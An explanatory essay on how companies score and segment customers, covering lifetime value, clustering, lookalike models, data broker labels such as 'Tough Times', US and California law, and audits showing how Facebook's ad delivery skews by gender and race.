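# How companies sort customers into valuable and wasteful groups, and the harm of scoring people by statistical resemblance

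## How companies rank customers by value and group them by resemblance

Customer scoring means predicting how people will behave, or how much profit they will bring, and treating them differently based on the prediction. Companies use scores to choose who sees an advertisement, who gets a discount and how long a caller waits for an agent. In some industries, scores also affect the prices people pay or whether their loan applications are approved. The prediction seldom comes from a person's own record alone, and much of it is based on what other people with similar data did. The dispute over scoring is largely about whether it is fair to treat people this way.

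Marketers call people *targets* if they expect them to be worth the cost of reaching or serving, and *waste* if they expect them not to repay that cost. This division is a theme of *The Daily You* (2012), by Joseph Turow, a professor of communication at the University of Pennsylvania. When advertisers bought billboards and magazine pages, they addressed everyone at once, so some share of the audience was unavoidably waste. Once companies could follow individuals from site to site, they could classify a particular person as waste.

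In the book's opening passage, Turow wrote that advertisers were tailoring what people see to "marketing reputations we don't even know we have". He gave Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, the example of two airline passengers who see different seat maps, so that one pays $25 for an aisle seat and the other does not. He says this leads to "reputation silos", a phrase he also used in the radio interview behind WUNC's *How Companies Are 'Defining Your Worth' Online*. A silo is a bundle of ads, discounts and eventually news and entertainment that fits a marketer's picture of a person, who cannot compare it with a neighbor's. Turow pointed out in Annenberg School for Communication's *Privacy in the Era of Big Data* that marketers lose interest in people as they age, so "today's winner could be tomorrow's loser".

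Turow forecast a lot of this. He compared the tracking industry of 2012 to the early days of aviation, and mentioned that he still got ads for dating sites despite being happily married. He told Digiday that he had nothing "intrinsically against targeting and segmentation"; he objects to people having no say in how companies use their data. His 2026 book, which New Books Network's *The Problem with Personalization* summarizes, extends the argument to advertisers who use predictive AI to find out what influences a person and generative AI to act on it.

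Oscar Gandy, another communication scholar at Pennsylvania, described this kind of sorting in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), nineteen years before *The Daily You*. The title alludes to the panopticon, a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell, and which the philosopher Michel Foucault used as an image of modern power. Gandy was less concerned with surveillance itself than with how organizations use what they learn. *Panoptic sorting…with a twist of lime* (Zimmer, 2006) quotes his definition, in which organizations collect the information people generate as citizens, employees and consumers, and use it to control their access to goods and services. *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort* (Crawford, 2022) lists the steps as identification, classification and assessment. Gandy thought that classifying people always meant assessing them, because assigning a person to a class already involves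 judging the person's worth. He expected the poor to fare worst. *A Turn to Gandy From Inside The Panoptic Sort* (Virgilio, 2022) quotes a passage in which he describes poor people, especially poor people of color, as regarded in the market as "damaged goods". Gandy doubted that anyone could reform the system at all, whereas Turow would let targeting continue with people's knowledge and permission.

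### Lifetime value

The standard measure of a customer's worth is *customer lifetime value*, the predicted profit from a customer over the whole relationship, in today's money. The usual formula uses three numbers. The yearly margin, m, is the profit the customer brings in a year. The retention rate, r, is the chance that the customer stays from one year to the next. The discount rate, d, is how much less the company values money that arrives a year later.

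lifetime value = m·r / (1 + d − r)

The formula above adds up the profit expected from a customer in every future year, in today's money. The chance that the customer is still there after one year is r, after two years r², and after three years r³. Multiplying each chance by m gives the expected profit for that year, and dividing by (1 + d) for each year of waiting converts it into today's money. The total is m·r/(1+d) + m·r²/(1+d)² + m·r³/(1+d)³ and so on. Each term is the previous one times r/(1+d), so the series adds up to the formula. Saylor Academy's *Customer Lifetime Value* states that margins and retention rates must stay constant, which may not hold for real customers. For instance, the appendix in O'Reilly's *Estimating Customer Lifetime Value (CLV)* acknowledges that studies conflict on whether customers become more profitable the longer they stay.

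For example, two new customers, Ruth and Carl, might spend the same amount and each bring a company $100 of profit in any year they stay. The discount rate is 10 percent, and the company puts Ruth's chance of staying each year at 90 percent and Carl's at 60 percent. Ruth's lifetime value is 100 × 0.9 / (1.1 − 0.9), or $450, and Carl's is 100 × 0.6 / (1.1 − 0.6), or $120. If the ads and welcome discount needed to win a customer cost $150, the company would gain $300 on Ruth and lose $30 on Carl, so it would class Ruth as a target and Carl as waste.

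| Yearly chance of staying | Average stay | Lifetime value | After the $150 cost | Lifetime value if the first year's profit counts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Ruth) | 10 years | $450 | +$300 | $550 |
| 80% | 5 years | $267 | +$117 | $367 |
| 70% | 3.3 years | $175 | +$25 | $275 |
| 60% (Carl) | 2.5 years | $120 | −$30 | $220 |

Whether a customer is a target can depend on a bookkeeping choice about when to start counting profit. The formula in the example counts no profit until a year has passed, and then only if the customer has stayed. CLV Calculator, a site for marketers, warns that this version suits existing customers. A textbook chapter, *Customer Lifetime Value*, counts the first year's profit immediately, which changes the formula to m·(1+d)/(1+d−r) and adds $100 to each customer's value in the table. Carl is then worth $220, which makes him a target too. With a $150 cost,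 the chance of staying that makes a customer a target is 66 percent under the first formula and about 37 percent under the second.

Carl's 60 percent retention rate describes a group of past customers, since Carl himself will either stay or leave. Course slides titled *Customer Lifetime Value* list among the model's assumptions that retention rates are based on historical averages, but a new customer has no history with the company to average. The company therefore looks at past customers who resembled Carl when they joined, perhaps in age, neighborhood or the ad that brought them in. It finds that 60 in 100 of them were still customers a year later and records 0.6 as Carl's retention rate.

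In the example, a customer who stays two years brings in about $174 in today's money, enough to cover the $150 cost, while one who leaves after a year brings in $91. The chance of staying two years is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, in Carl's group and 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, in Ruth's. So although the company is right about each group on average, it misjudges the 36 of every 100 people in the "waste" group who would have repaid the cost and the 19 of every 100 "targets" who will not. It will discover its mistakes among the targets because it can see them leave, but if it never courts Carl, it will never learn whether he would have repaid the cost.

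Lifetime value also governs how companies treat existing customers. Smart Customer Service's *Are Companies Using 'Customer Scores' to Prioritize Callers for Service?* quotes Peter Fader, a marketing professor at Wharton, as saying that "not all customers deserve a company's best efforts." Gupta and Lehmann's *What Are Your Customers Really Worth* reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab set up its call centers so that the best customers never waited more than 15 seconds, while others could wait as long as 10 minutes.

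### Clustering people into segments

To borrow a retention rate, a company needs a way to decide which customers resemble each other. An old and still common way is to divide customers into *segments*, groups of people who get one label because their data look alike. Analysts often form segments by cluster analysis. In one widely used version, the analyst describes each customer by a row of numbers, such as visits per month and the share of purchases made on sale, and rescales the numbers so that no single one dominates. She chooses how many groups she wants and places that many provisional centers among the customers. The software assigns every customer to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its assigned customers, and repeats both steps until hardly anyone changes groups. The analyst then looks at the averages and names each group.

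Suppose a shop divides its customers into two groups. On average, customers in one group visit twice a month and make 80 percent of their purchases on sale, while those in the other visit eight times and make 15 percent on sale. Someone in marketing names the groups "bargain hunters" and "regulars". A new customer with three visits and 70 percent of purchases on sale is placed with the bargain hunters, and the company applies its beliefs about that group to the newcomer, including how long they will stay. The calculation is mechanical, but people choose the data, the number of groups and the names. A different analyst could have drawn the boundary so that the same customer was grouped with the regulars.

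Personalized marketing still relies on segments, Turow (2022) argues in *Prescience and Integrity in The Panoptic Sort*. He used to think that personalization had taken marketers beyond segments, but rereading Gandy changed his mind. Gandy had noted that the technique which produces a segment also produces a profile, a set of ranges on key variables, against which a company can compare any individual. Turow now describes personalization as tailoring a message to the combination of segments that seems to make up one person. He imagines a woman walking past the diapers in a supermarket with the store's app open. A sensor registers her phone, software combines her age, family size and purchase history, and she receives a deep discount on a large box of Pampers. The offer is tailored to her, but it is based on generalizations about other shoppers of her age, with families and purchases like hers.

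### Scoring newcomers by the nearest known customers

Segments are coarse because everyone in one gets the same treatment. A *similarity model* instead measures how similar each new person is to people who already buy, without sorting anyone into groups. Facebook's lookalike audiences, which let an advertiser reach people who resemble its existing customers, are one example. Foster Provost, a New York University professor and a founder of the ad-targeting firm M6D (Media6Degrees), described an early version in his slides *Machine Learning for Display Advertising* (Provost, 2010). In his account, a "browser" is the web software on one device, which the firm recognizes by a cookie, a small identifying file.

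1. The firm notes which browsers have visited the advertiser's site or bought something there. These are the seeds.
2. It collects the web pages that millions of other browsers have visited, with the identities of both browsers and pages scrambled.
3. It links browsers that visited the same pages and measures how near each unknown browser lies to the seeds, for example by counting shared pages or by finding the single most similar seed.
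4. A statistical model combines these measures into one score. The firm ranks the browsers and bids for the chance to show ads to those at the top.

A patent application by Hook, Provost and colleagues describes the score in much the same way, as an aggregated distance between a candidate and the seeds. By Provost's figures, across a sample of campaigns in one December, the browsers that M6D picked visited the advertiser's site at a median of five times the baseline rate. The ranking therefore found likely visitors, but the ratio doesn't measure how many of them came because of the ad.

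Provost's slides also describe an older experiment in which a company selling a new communications service used an elaborate segmentation model to choose whom to approach. Among the people the model picked who had no direct contact with an existing customer, 0.28 percent bought, compared with 1.35 percent of those who had such contact. The company then tried people who had such contact but whom the model had not considered good prospects, and 0.83 percent of them bought. These people were waste only according to that model, and they bought at about three times the rate of the picked people without a contact. Even in the best group, more than 98 people in 100 did not buy, so a high score in advertising usually means that a person is less unlikely to buy than others are.

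### Scoring without a name

A company can do all of this without knowing who anyone is. A reviewer of Turow's *The Daily You* (2012) complained in Times Higher Education that Turow wrote about M6D as if it knew the identities of the people it targeted. The reviewer argued that Provost had spent his career building systems that avoid personally identifiable information, and that he deserved applause for it rather than being grouped with firms that had tried less hard.

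This seems right as a description of the technology. Raeder, Dalessandro and Perlich (2014) explain in *Considering Privacy in Predictive Modeling Applications* how the system worked at Dstillery, M6D's successor. A browser gets a high score if the sites in its history correlate with purchases, and a very low score if they correlate negatively. The advertiser's budget determines how far down the ranking the ads go. If a person deletes her cookies, the system treats her as someone new.

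But Turow's complaint holds even when the profiles are anonymous. He told WUNC that he was "not a fan" of the distinction between anonymous and named, because a person whom companies know only by an identification number is still treated according to the profile. He is right. Anonymity can keep a stranger from learning what Carl reads, but Carl still gets the worse offer because companies tie it to the cookie in his browser.

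Leaving out names does not exclude other personal traits either. For one cell-phone campaign, Provost asked an audience-measurement firm to profile the seeds and their closest neighbors. The firm profiled both groups as female, Hispanic, young, low-income and without college, although the matching had used only page visits. Provost cautioned that people who share demographics often do not share interests, and vice versa. Raeder and colleagues found that adding demographic labels to browsing data did not significantly improve their predictions. One likely reason is that browsing histories already contain much of the same information.

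Their paper acknowledges two further limits. First, a detailed enough history can identify a person without a name. Many people have seen seven children's films and fourteen action films, but very few have seen the same twenty-one. Second, the scrambling technique they recommend to protect privacy in advertising would make a credit model harder to check for discrimination. The technique stores each web address only as a position in a huge table of numbers, so a reviewer could no longer see what had gone into the model.

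### What companies and customers gain

The commercial argument for sorting customers is a good one, though critics tend to give it little attention. Winning and serving customers costs money, and a company that spends the same on everyone spends much of it on people who do not want what it sells. Gupta and Lehmann cite a study of American banks in the early 1990s in which only 30 percent of a typical bank's customers were profitable over the long run. They recommend that companies find ways to make the others profitable, cut what they spend on them, or "fire" them. For "free riders", such as shoppers who buy only the loss leaders, they suggest less service or higher charges. This advice is unsentimental, but if companies ignore it, other customers may have to cover the losses.

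Customers can also benefit from scoring and targeting. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, reviewed 49 scores for *Consumer Protection* (2022) and noted that targeting can help people learn about products they may want and get discounts they would not otherwise have received. Fraud scores can stop a thief from using a stolen card. The *Times Higher Education* reviewer argued from an economic perspective that if competition from Google pushed other publishers to improve their ad targeting, that sounded like a better product, and that Turow had not shown who was hurt. The reviewer accepted that poorer households may see ads for Fords instead of Bentleys, but questioned how seeing ads for Bentleys would help them.

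The question is hard to answer for car ads but easier for credit. GAO cites a warning from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, that people with low marketing scores may see ads only for subprime loans, which are expensive loans meant for risky borrowers, and cannot do anything about it if they do not know the scores exist. Ten years after the reviewer demanded numbers, GAO found no information on how many consumers such risks affect, and blamed the secrecy around the scores.

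### What US law covers

*Indirect discrimination*, which American lawyers call disparate impact, is one of three legal ideas that recur when people challenge a score. It occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, without sufficient justification, even if nobody intends it. Under the US rules on credit as GAO described them in May 2022, a lender's practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effect unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way.

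A *proxy* is a data point that stands in for another trait, as a postcode can for race where neighborhoods are segregated. Because of proxies, deleting the race column from a database does not remove information about race. The advocacy group Consumer Reports told GAO that several harmless-looking facts, such as where a person buys groceries and went to college, can together reveal race even if none does alone. Proxies can also misrepresent what a company wants to predict. GAO recounts a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a score used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had excluded race and used past medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the Black patients got lower scores and were less likely to get the extra care.

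A company must send someone an *adverse action notice* when it refuses them credit, insurance or a job, or offers them worse terms, because of certain reports or scores. This notice is often the only way a person finds out that a score existed. The duty to send it comes mainly from the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law also gives people the right to dispute inaccurate or incomplete information in their reports (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to make available their specific reasons for turning an applicant down.

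The Fair Credit Reporting Act reaches a score only if all of the following hold, according to GAO:

- the score relates to a consumer's credit or personal characteristics;
- it comes from a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business such as a credit bureau that supplies reports on people to others;
- someone uses it, or expects to use it, to determine whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes, among them housing.

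Most marketing does not meet the eligibility test, because choosing whom to show an ad does not legally count as refusing anyone anything. GAO cites a 2020 federal court ruling, *Skiles v. Tesla*, for the point that an invitation to apply for a credit card is not a decision about who may have one. The law typically wouldn't cover Ruth's and Carl's lifetime values for another reason as well, which is that a company that scores customers for its own use is not buying a report from an agency. So a bank that rejects Carl's application based on a credit report must send him a notice. If a bank instead uses a marketing score and never invites him to apply, it generally doesn't have to tell him, and he has no refusal to contest.

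EU data-protection law differs in that its rights apply to personal data in general. In the United States, the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued in *The Scored Society* (2014) that people should be able to inspect and challenge the scores that affect them. In 2022, GAO asked Congress to consider rights to see and correct the data behind consumer scores. By February 2025, according to the status note on GAO's *Consumer Protection*, one bill about children's digital services had stalled and nobody had proposed anything further.

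## The consumer segments that data brokers sell

Companies that know little about a person can buy information from *data brokers*, which sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with. Brokers sell some plain facts, such as dates of birth, but much of what they sell is ready-made consumer segments. The buyer usually cannot see how the broker decided who belongs in a segment.

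### From a purchase to an advertisement

The FTC's *Data Brokers* (2014) is the most detailed official account of the trade. For the report, the agency ordered nine companies to explain where they got their data and what they did with it. One of its examples is a segment called "Soccer Moms", which might include all women aged 21 to 45 who have children and have bought sporting goods in the past two years. The report also describes a fictional consumer, Jane Doe, who is 36 and has an interest in children and recreational sports. If Jane has children, buying a pair of shin guards would be enough to place her in that segment.

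The store can sell a record of the purchase, with the date, price and type of payment. That record may pass through several brokers, since the nine companies got most of their data from other brokers and seven of them traded data with each other. The FTC thought Jane would find it virtually impossible to trace a fact about herself back to its source.

The broker then has to attach the purchase to the right person. Some brokers require an exact match of name and address, while others accept a near match and might attribute the shin guards to a Jane Dae at the same address. Sources also contradict each other. If two give a customer's age as 25, one as 26 and two as between 25 and 35, one broker's software might select 25.

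Brokers then infer interests and loyalties, such as an interest in boating from a boating license or loyalty to Ford from the purchase of two Fords in a row. To build a segment such as people likely to buy camping gear, a broker labels everyone who resembles last year's buyers, so the segment can include people who have never looked at camping gear.

An advertiser that wants to reach the "Soccer Moms" segment can buy a mailing list or ask the broker to find them online. To find them online, the broker buys a website's list of registered users and compares it with its own files. The next time a matching user logs in, the broker places a cookie in her browser that carries her labels but not her name. Advertisers can then reach her on other sites for as long as the cookie lasts.

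### Labels for poverty and illness

Few people would object to being labelled a "Soccer Mom", but the Senate Commerce Committee's *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013), a staff report on nine brokers, highlighted segments with names like "Rural and Barely Making It", "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers" and "Tough Start: Young Single Parents". Experian, a credit bureau that also sells marketing data, described its "Hard Times" segment as "the poorest lifestyle segment in the nation". Five months later, the FTC also reported segments called "Financially Challenged", "Thrifty Elders" and "Urban Scramble", the last of which contained many low-income Latino and African American consumers.

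The brokers also had health labels, such as "Diabetes Interest" and "Cholesterol Focus". People supply some of the information behind such labels themselves. Every January, the broker Epsilon mailed a survey to about 36 million households, offering coupons and a chance to win $10,000, and about 5.2 million returned it. The survey asked whether anyone in the household had conditions such as depression, bipolar disorder or Parkinson's disease. The main US medical-privacy law does not apply to the brokers in the FTC's study, because it covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the like.

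A much larger collection came to light in 2023, after Wolfie Christl of the research group Cracked Labs found a spreadsheet on the website of Xandr, an advertising platform that Microsoft had bought from AT&T, and shared it with journalists. The Markup's *From "Heavy Purchasers" of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) describes its 650,000 rows, each with the name of a segment and its supplier. The file dated from May 2021 and listed 93 suppliers. Companies owned by Oracle supplied 36 percent of the rows. The file named no individuals. Some rows were keyword lists for keeping ads away from unwelcome news, and others had expired, so fewer than 650,000 labels were in use.

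Even so, the file had thousands of sensitive entries, including segments for people with a "propensity for" depression, stroke or liver disease, for heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests, and for people who feel they "get a raw deal out of life". "Retiring on Empty" and "Credit Crunched", which Senate staff had singled out in 2013, were still there eight years later. Experian seems to have given "Hard Times" a gentler name, "Tough Times". Its 2014 description of "Tough Times" is nearly word for word its earlier description of "Hard Times", except that "down-scale" singles have become "lower income" ones.

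A spokesperson for the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade body to which Xandr belonged, told The Markup that segments don't necessarily rely on sensitive data, because suppliers can also build them from models or lookalikes. That is true, but advertisers can still label a woman as prone to depression without seeing her medical records if she reads the same pages as depressed people.

### How often the labels are right

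Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, compared brokers' labels with what people had said about themselves. In late 2016 they matched labels from a data marketplace to the cookies of survey panel members, who had given their age and gender and, in many cases, their interests. For each label, they counted how many of the browsers a broker had marked belonged to someone who fit it. They repeated this with 19 brokers across four countries. In a separate test early that year, six ad-buying platforms ran a charity campaign in Australia aimed at men aged 25 to 54, choosing both the data and the websites. The last row of the table gives that campaign's result.

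| Label | Labeled people who fit | People in general who fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.78 |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |
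| Male, aged 25–54, using ad-buying platforms | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |

On average, fewer than half of the browsers that a broker had marked as male belonged to men, which is worse than picking browsers at random if half the panel was male. If women outnumbered men in the panel, the brokers did better than this comparison suggests. Shared devices explain part of the error. The labels were right 37 percent of the time in households with children and 51 percent in those without.

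The interest labels are less impressive than they look, because most people like sports anyway. The benchmarks probably also make the brokers look more accurate than they are. A panel member counted as interested in travel if she wished to travel even once, but the benchmark for the general public was the share of Australians with a passport. Many people without passports would like to travel, so that benchmark probably understates the public's interest.

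Whether bought segments are worth their price depends on the ad. Neumann and colleagues estimated that a targeted banner campaign cost about 2.5 times as much as an untargeted one but reached the right people only 2.2 times as often. Video ads cost more to place, so targeting raised the total cost by only 58 percent and was worth the expense. Neumann and Tucker later studied ads for people who make their companies' technology purchases. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, they found that advertisers did better with their own demographic data, or with the context in which the ad appeared, than with bought segments.

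These tests covered age, gender and everyday interests, but not labels such as "Tough Times" or "propensity for depression". The accuracy of those labels is harder to check because few people would tell a survey panel about their debts. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports five field tests with 15 brokers, which found that people with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have an accurate one. The paper links this to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own, since poorer people leave less data for brokers to collect.

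Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski also found a gap by ethnicity when they audited one broker's coverage of voters in North Carolina. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, they report that the broker had a record with the correct age for 64 percent of white voters but only 51 percent of Hispanic voters. They caution that they examined a single service, which nobody uses for decisions on credit, housing or jobs.

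### Why wrong and right labels do different harm

People who are mislabeled get the wrong offers and seldom learn about the label. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the grocery chain Food Lion for its data on him and learned that it had labeled his household "Tough Times". He said that he and his wife do pretty well and that the income figures "were way off". He suspected that the company had judged him by the low-income area around the store where he shopped.

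Mistakes of this kind don't appear to be rare. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), researchers used California's privacy law to request their own data. Four brokers returned vague or contradictory inferences, and two had wrongly concluded that a researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. Some errors come from the way the data is sold. For *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers submitted invented consumers' details to websites that collect sales leads and looked at what buyers received. One site, QuoteWizard, asked for income as a range but sold only the top figure, so a person who selected $50,000 to $75,000 would appear to earn $75,000.

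People with little or no profile data miss out on offers altogether. In *Algorithmic Exclusion*, Tucker (2023) uses the title phrase for the harm that algorithms cause when data are sparse or missing. In slides on the income research, Neumann and Tucker ask whether the privacy debate has its priorities reversed, since accurate profiling is mostly a problem for the rich and inaccuracy may matter more to people on low incomes.

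I would not go that far, some readers will think, and the Senate staff's evidence gives them a reason.

 

An accurate label can do serious damage when a swindler or an expensive lender uses it to choose whom to approach. The Senate Commerce Committee recounted a New York Times investigation of the broker InfoUSA, which had advertised lists such as "Suffering Seniors", for older people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and "Oldies but Goodies", for people it described as gullible. InfoUSA sold the name of a 92-year-old Army veteran to a scam artist, and telemarketing criminals raided the veteran's bank account. Tim Hwang, an author who doubts that most ad targeting works, told The Markup that it does work in some cases. He said that when a company knows a person has no money in the bank, it is a great time to sell them a very expensive loan.

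The two harms need different remedies. Bowers would benefit from a right to see and correct his label. The veteran needed a limit on who could buy his entry, since correcting it would only have made him easier to find. Better data on poor households would reduce mistakes like the one about Bowers, but it would also improve the lists that predatory lenders use.

### The defense that segments are only marketing

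The industry's main defense is that a segment affects which ads people see, not whether they are eligible for anything. The broker contracts that Senate staff reviewed required customers to obey the ban on using marketing data for eligibility decisions. Next TV's *Senate Data Broker Report* quotes the Direct Marketing Association's complaint that the staff had overlooked the "tremendous value" that data-driven marketing has for consumers. The defense is mostly sound legally. The FTC agreed that a lender can generally use a "Financially Challenged" list to advertise subprime loans without triggering the Fair Credit Reporting Act, unless it is making pre-approved offers.

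The credit bureau Experian sold ChoiceScore, a marketing tool for reaching "under-banked" consumers, among whom it included widows, recent graduates and military personnel. The tool included a risk score for identifying "the most and least desirable consumers", and Experian suggested using it to drop people who were less likely to get approved. A lender that followed this suggestion would be acting on a guess about people's applications before they could apply. Equifax, another credit bureau, offered marketers averages based on FICO scores, the standard US credit scores, to help them choose whom to invite.

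Many of Equifax's marketing scores were averages or estimates that it assigned to everyone who shared a nine-digit postal code. The company told the committee that it therefore held no data about any particular consumer, and so offered no right to see or correct the scores. But if a company treats Jane according to her neighbors' average, it is using that average as information about her, and she has more reason to contest it than she would have to contest a figure based on her own record.

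The contracts also work only if they are enforced. InfoUSA employees routinely ignored the company's rules against selling to known fraudsters. In the 2026 study of sales leads, the researchers could buy their test profiles, including date of birth, height, weight and income, from sellers that did not verify who was buying. Personal data is also used outside marketing. According to *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), General Motors sold driving data to two brokers without its customers' consent, and the brokers turned the data into risk scores for car insurers.

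Critics also have limited evidence of how buyers use the segments. The Senate staff did not examine whether anyone had used the lists of financially vulnerable people harmfully, and Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon refused to name their customers. "We don't really know very much about how these segments are used," FTC Commissioner Julie Brill said in the Los Angeles Times' *FTC calls for curbs on consumer data collection* (2014). The evidence that segments determine who gets an offer comes largely from sales brochures, which show what brokers thought their customers wanted. The brochures are enough to reject the defense for a product like ChoiceScore, but they don't show how many people lost an offer because of such a product.

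### Regulation up to late 2026

In 2014 the FTC asked Congress to consider a law that would let people see their data, opt out of its sale for marketing, and find the brokers through a central website. Ten years later Congress had passed no such law, and the agency was pursuing brokers one at a time. It announced settlements over location data with X-Mode and InMarket in January 2024, and with Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla that December. InMarket had sorted people into segments such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". The orders restrict what these companies may do with data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and churches. Such orders normally run for 20 years, but they bind only the companies they name and do little about labels that brokers derive from purchases, surveys or postcodes.

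In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, proposed to treat brokers that sell information about people's credit history, credit score, debt payments, or income or financial tier as consumer reporting agencies, generally regardless of how the buyer meant to use it. The rule would have removed much of brokers' defense that they sell labels like "Financially Challenged" only for marketing. The bureau, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that it was not necessary or appropriate at that time.

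California went furthest with its Delete Act of 2023. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a website created under the law to send one deletion request to every broker registered with the state. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the data, including inferences, with exceptions such as certain public records. A broker that fails to comply faces a fine of $200 per request for each day of delay.

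Deletion helps people who fear an accurate label more than people who miss out on offers because brokers know too little about them. It also applies only to data that brokers hold, so a Californian in Bowers's position would still have to ask the grocery chain to remove "Tough Times" from its own files.

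## Facebook's lookalike audiences and who gets to see an ad

Instead of using a data broker's labels, an advertiser on Facebook can upload a list of its own customers and ask Facebook to find people who resemble them. These people form a *lookalike audience*. Resemblance matters again at *ad delivery*, when Facebook chooses who sees the ad among the people the advertiser has allowed. Facebook's parent company, called Meta since 2021, makes that choice partly by predicting who will respond, even when the advertiser has asked to reach everyone.

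Who sees an ad matters little for most products, but US law forbids discrimination in the marketing of housing, jobs and credit. Researchers have repeatedly found that job ads went mostly to men or mostly to women when the advertiser hadn't chosen to target either.

### Finding people who resemble a customer list

To build a lookalike audience, the advertiser uploads names, email addresses or phone numbers, and Facebook matches them to its users to create a source list. The advertiser then picks a country and an audience size, from 1 to 10 percent of that country's population, and Facebook fills the audience with users who share "common qualities" with the people on the list.

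A company that ranks its customers by lifetime value can upload only the highest-ranked, so that Facebook looks for more people like Ruth and fewer like Carl. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026) describes a feature, added that April, that lets advertisers attach labels such as "HIGH_VALUE_CUSTOMERS" to the lists they upload.

### How an auction skews an ad aimed at everyone

Whenever Facebook has a chance to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

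total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score rates the ad's text and images. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Facebook choose the bid for each user, so Facebook's software controls every number in the formula and the advertiser sees none of them.

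Suppose a trucking company advertises for drivers and doesn't limit who can see the ad. Facebook bids $2 for a click and gives the ad a quality score of 0.01. It predicts a 3 percent chance that Carl will click and a 2 percent chance that Ruth will, because men who resemble Carl have clicked on such ads more often than women who resemble Ruth. The ad's total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 for Carl and 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 for Ruth. If a rival shoe ad has a total value of 0.06 for both of them, Carl sees the trucking ad and Ruth sees the shoe ad.

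Across thousands of people like Carl and Ruth, only men would see the trucking job ad, even though Facebook predicts that women would be two-thirds as interested as men. Real auctions would divide people less sharply because the competing ads vary, and the trucking ad would sometimes win the auction for Ruth. But because each auction has only one winner, a small difference in predicted interest can still lead to a large difference in who sees the ad.

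Competition between advertisers can skew who sees an ad even if Facebook expects men and women to be equally interested in it. If the shoe company bids more for women, so that its ad is worth 0.08 for Ruth, the trucking ad loses the auction for her even if it is worth 0.07. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an ad for careers in science and technology. The ad was meant to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw it because women cost more to reach.

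The best defense of skewed delivery is that it gives people ads they are more likely to want and gives advertisers more clicks for their money. Corpus and Koenecke acknowledge that where groups respond at different rates, equal delivery would make the system perform worse even if its predictions were perfect. The defense is weaker for job ads. Facebook estimated that 2 in every 100 women like Ruth would have clicked on the trucking ad. An auction that shows the ad only to men hides the job from those two women, who have no way of finding out because nobody rejected them.

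### Audits that run two ads at once

When a job ad reaches mostly men, an outsider can't tell whether the advertiser or the platform caused it. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues solved this problem in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) by buying ads themselves. The ads differed in content but had the same target audience, so any difference in who saw them had to come from Facebook's side of the process.

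Facebook showed the researchers' bodybuilding ads to an audience that was more than 80 percent male. It showed ads for supermarket jobs mostly to women and ads for lumber industry jobs mostly to men. The researchers also ran ads with almost fully transparent images, which looked blank to people but could still be read by software. The audiences were still skewed, so Facebook's software must have been predicting from the image who would be interested, before any viewers reacted to it.

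Race was harder to measure because Facebook reports the age, gender and region of an ad's viewers but not their race. The auditors therefore used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They uploaded only Black voters from some of the state's media markets and only white voters from the others, so they could work out how many viewers were Black from Facebook's report of where the viewers lived.

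Skewed ad delivery can also harm the people who see the ad. Corpus and Koenecke cite a later audit in which ads for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black users than white users. Like the veteran on InfoUSA's list, those users would have been better off if the advertiser had not reached them.

### Why removing the protected traits did not work

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for allowing landlords and real estate brokers to exclude protected groups from housing ads. They settled a year later, and Facebook agreed to build a modified lookalike tool for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences. The tool could not consider a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" field or ZIP code. The list did not include race, but ZIP code is a well-known proxy for it.

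Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether Facebook's Special Ad audiences were less biased than its lookalike audiences. They used voter records to make source lists whose composition they knew, and built both kinds of audience from each list. When every voter on the source list was a man, a generic ad for Google's search engine reached a lookalike audience that was over 99 percent male and a Special Ad audience that was over 95 percent male. When the listed voters were aged 18 to 24, the average age of both audiences was about 22.

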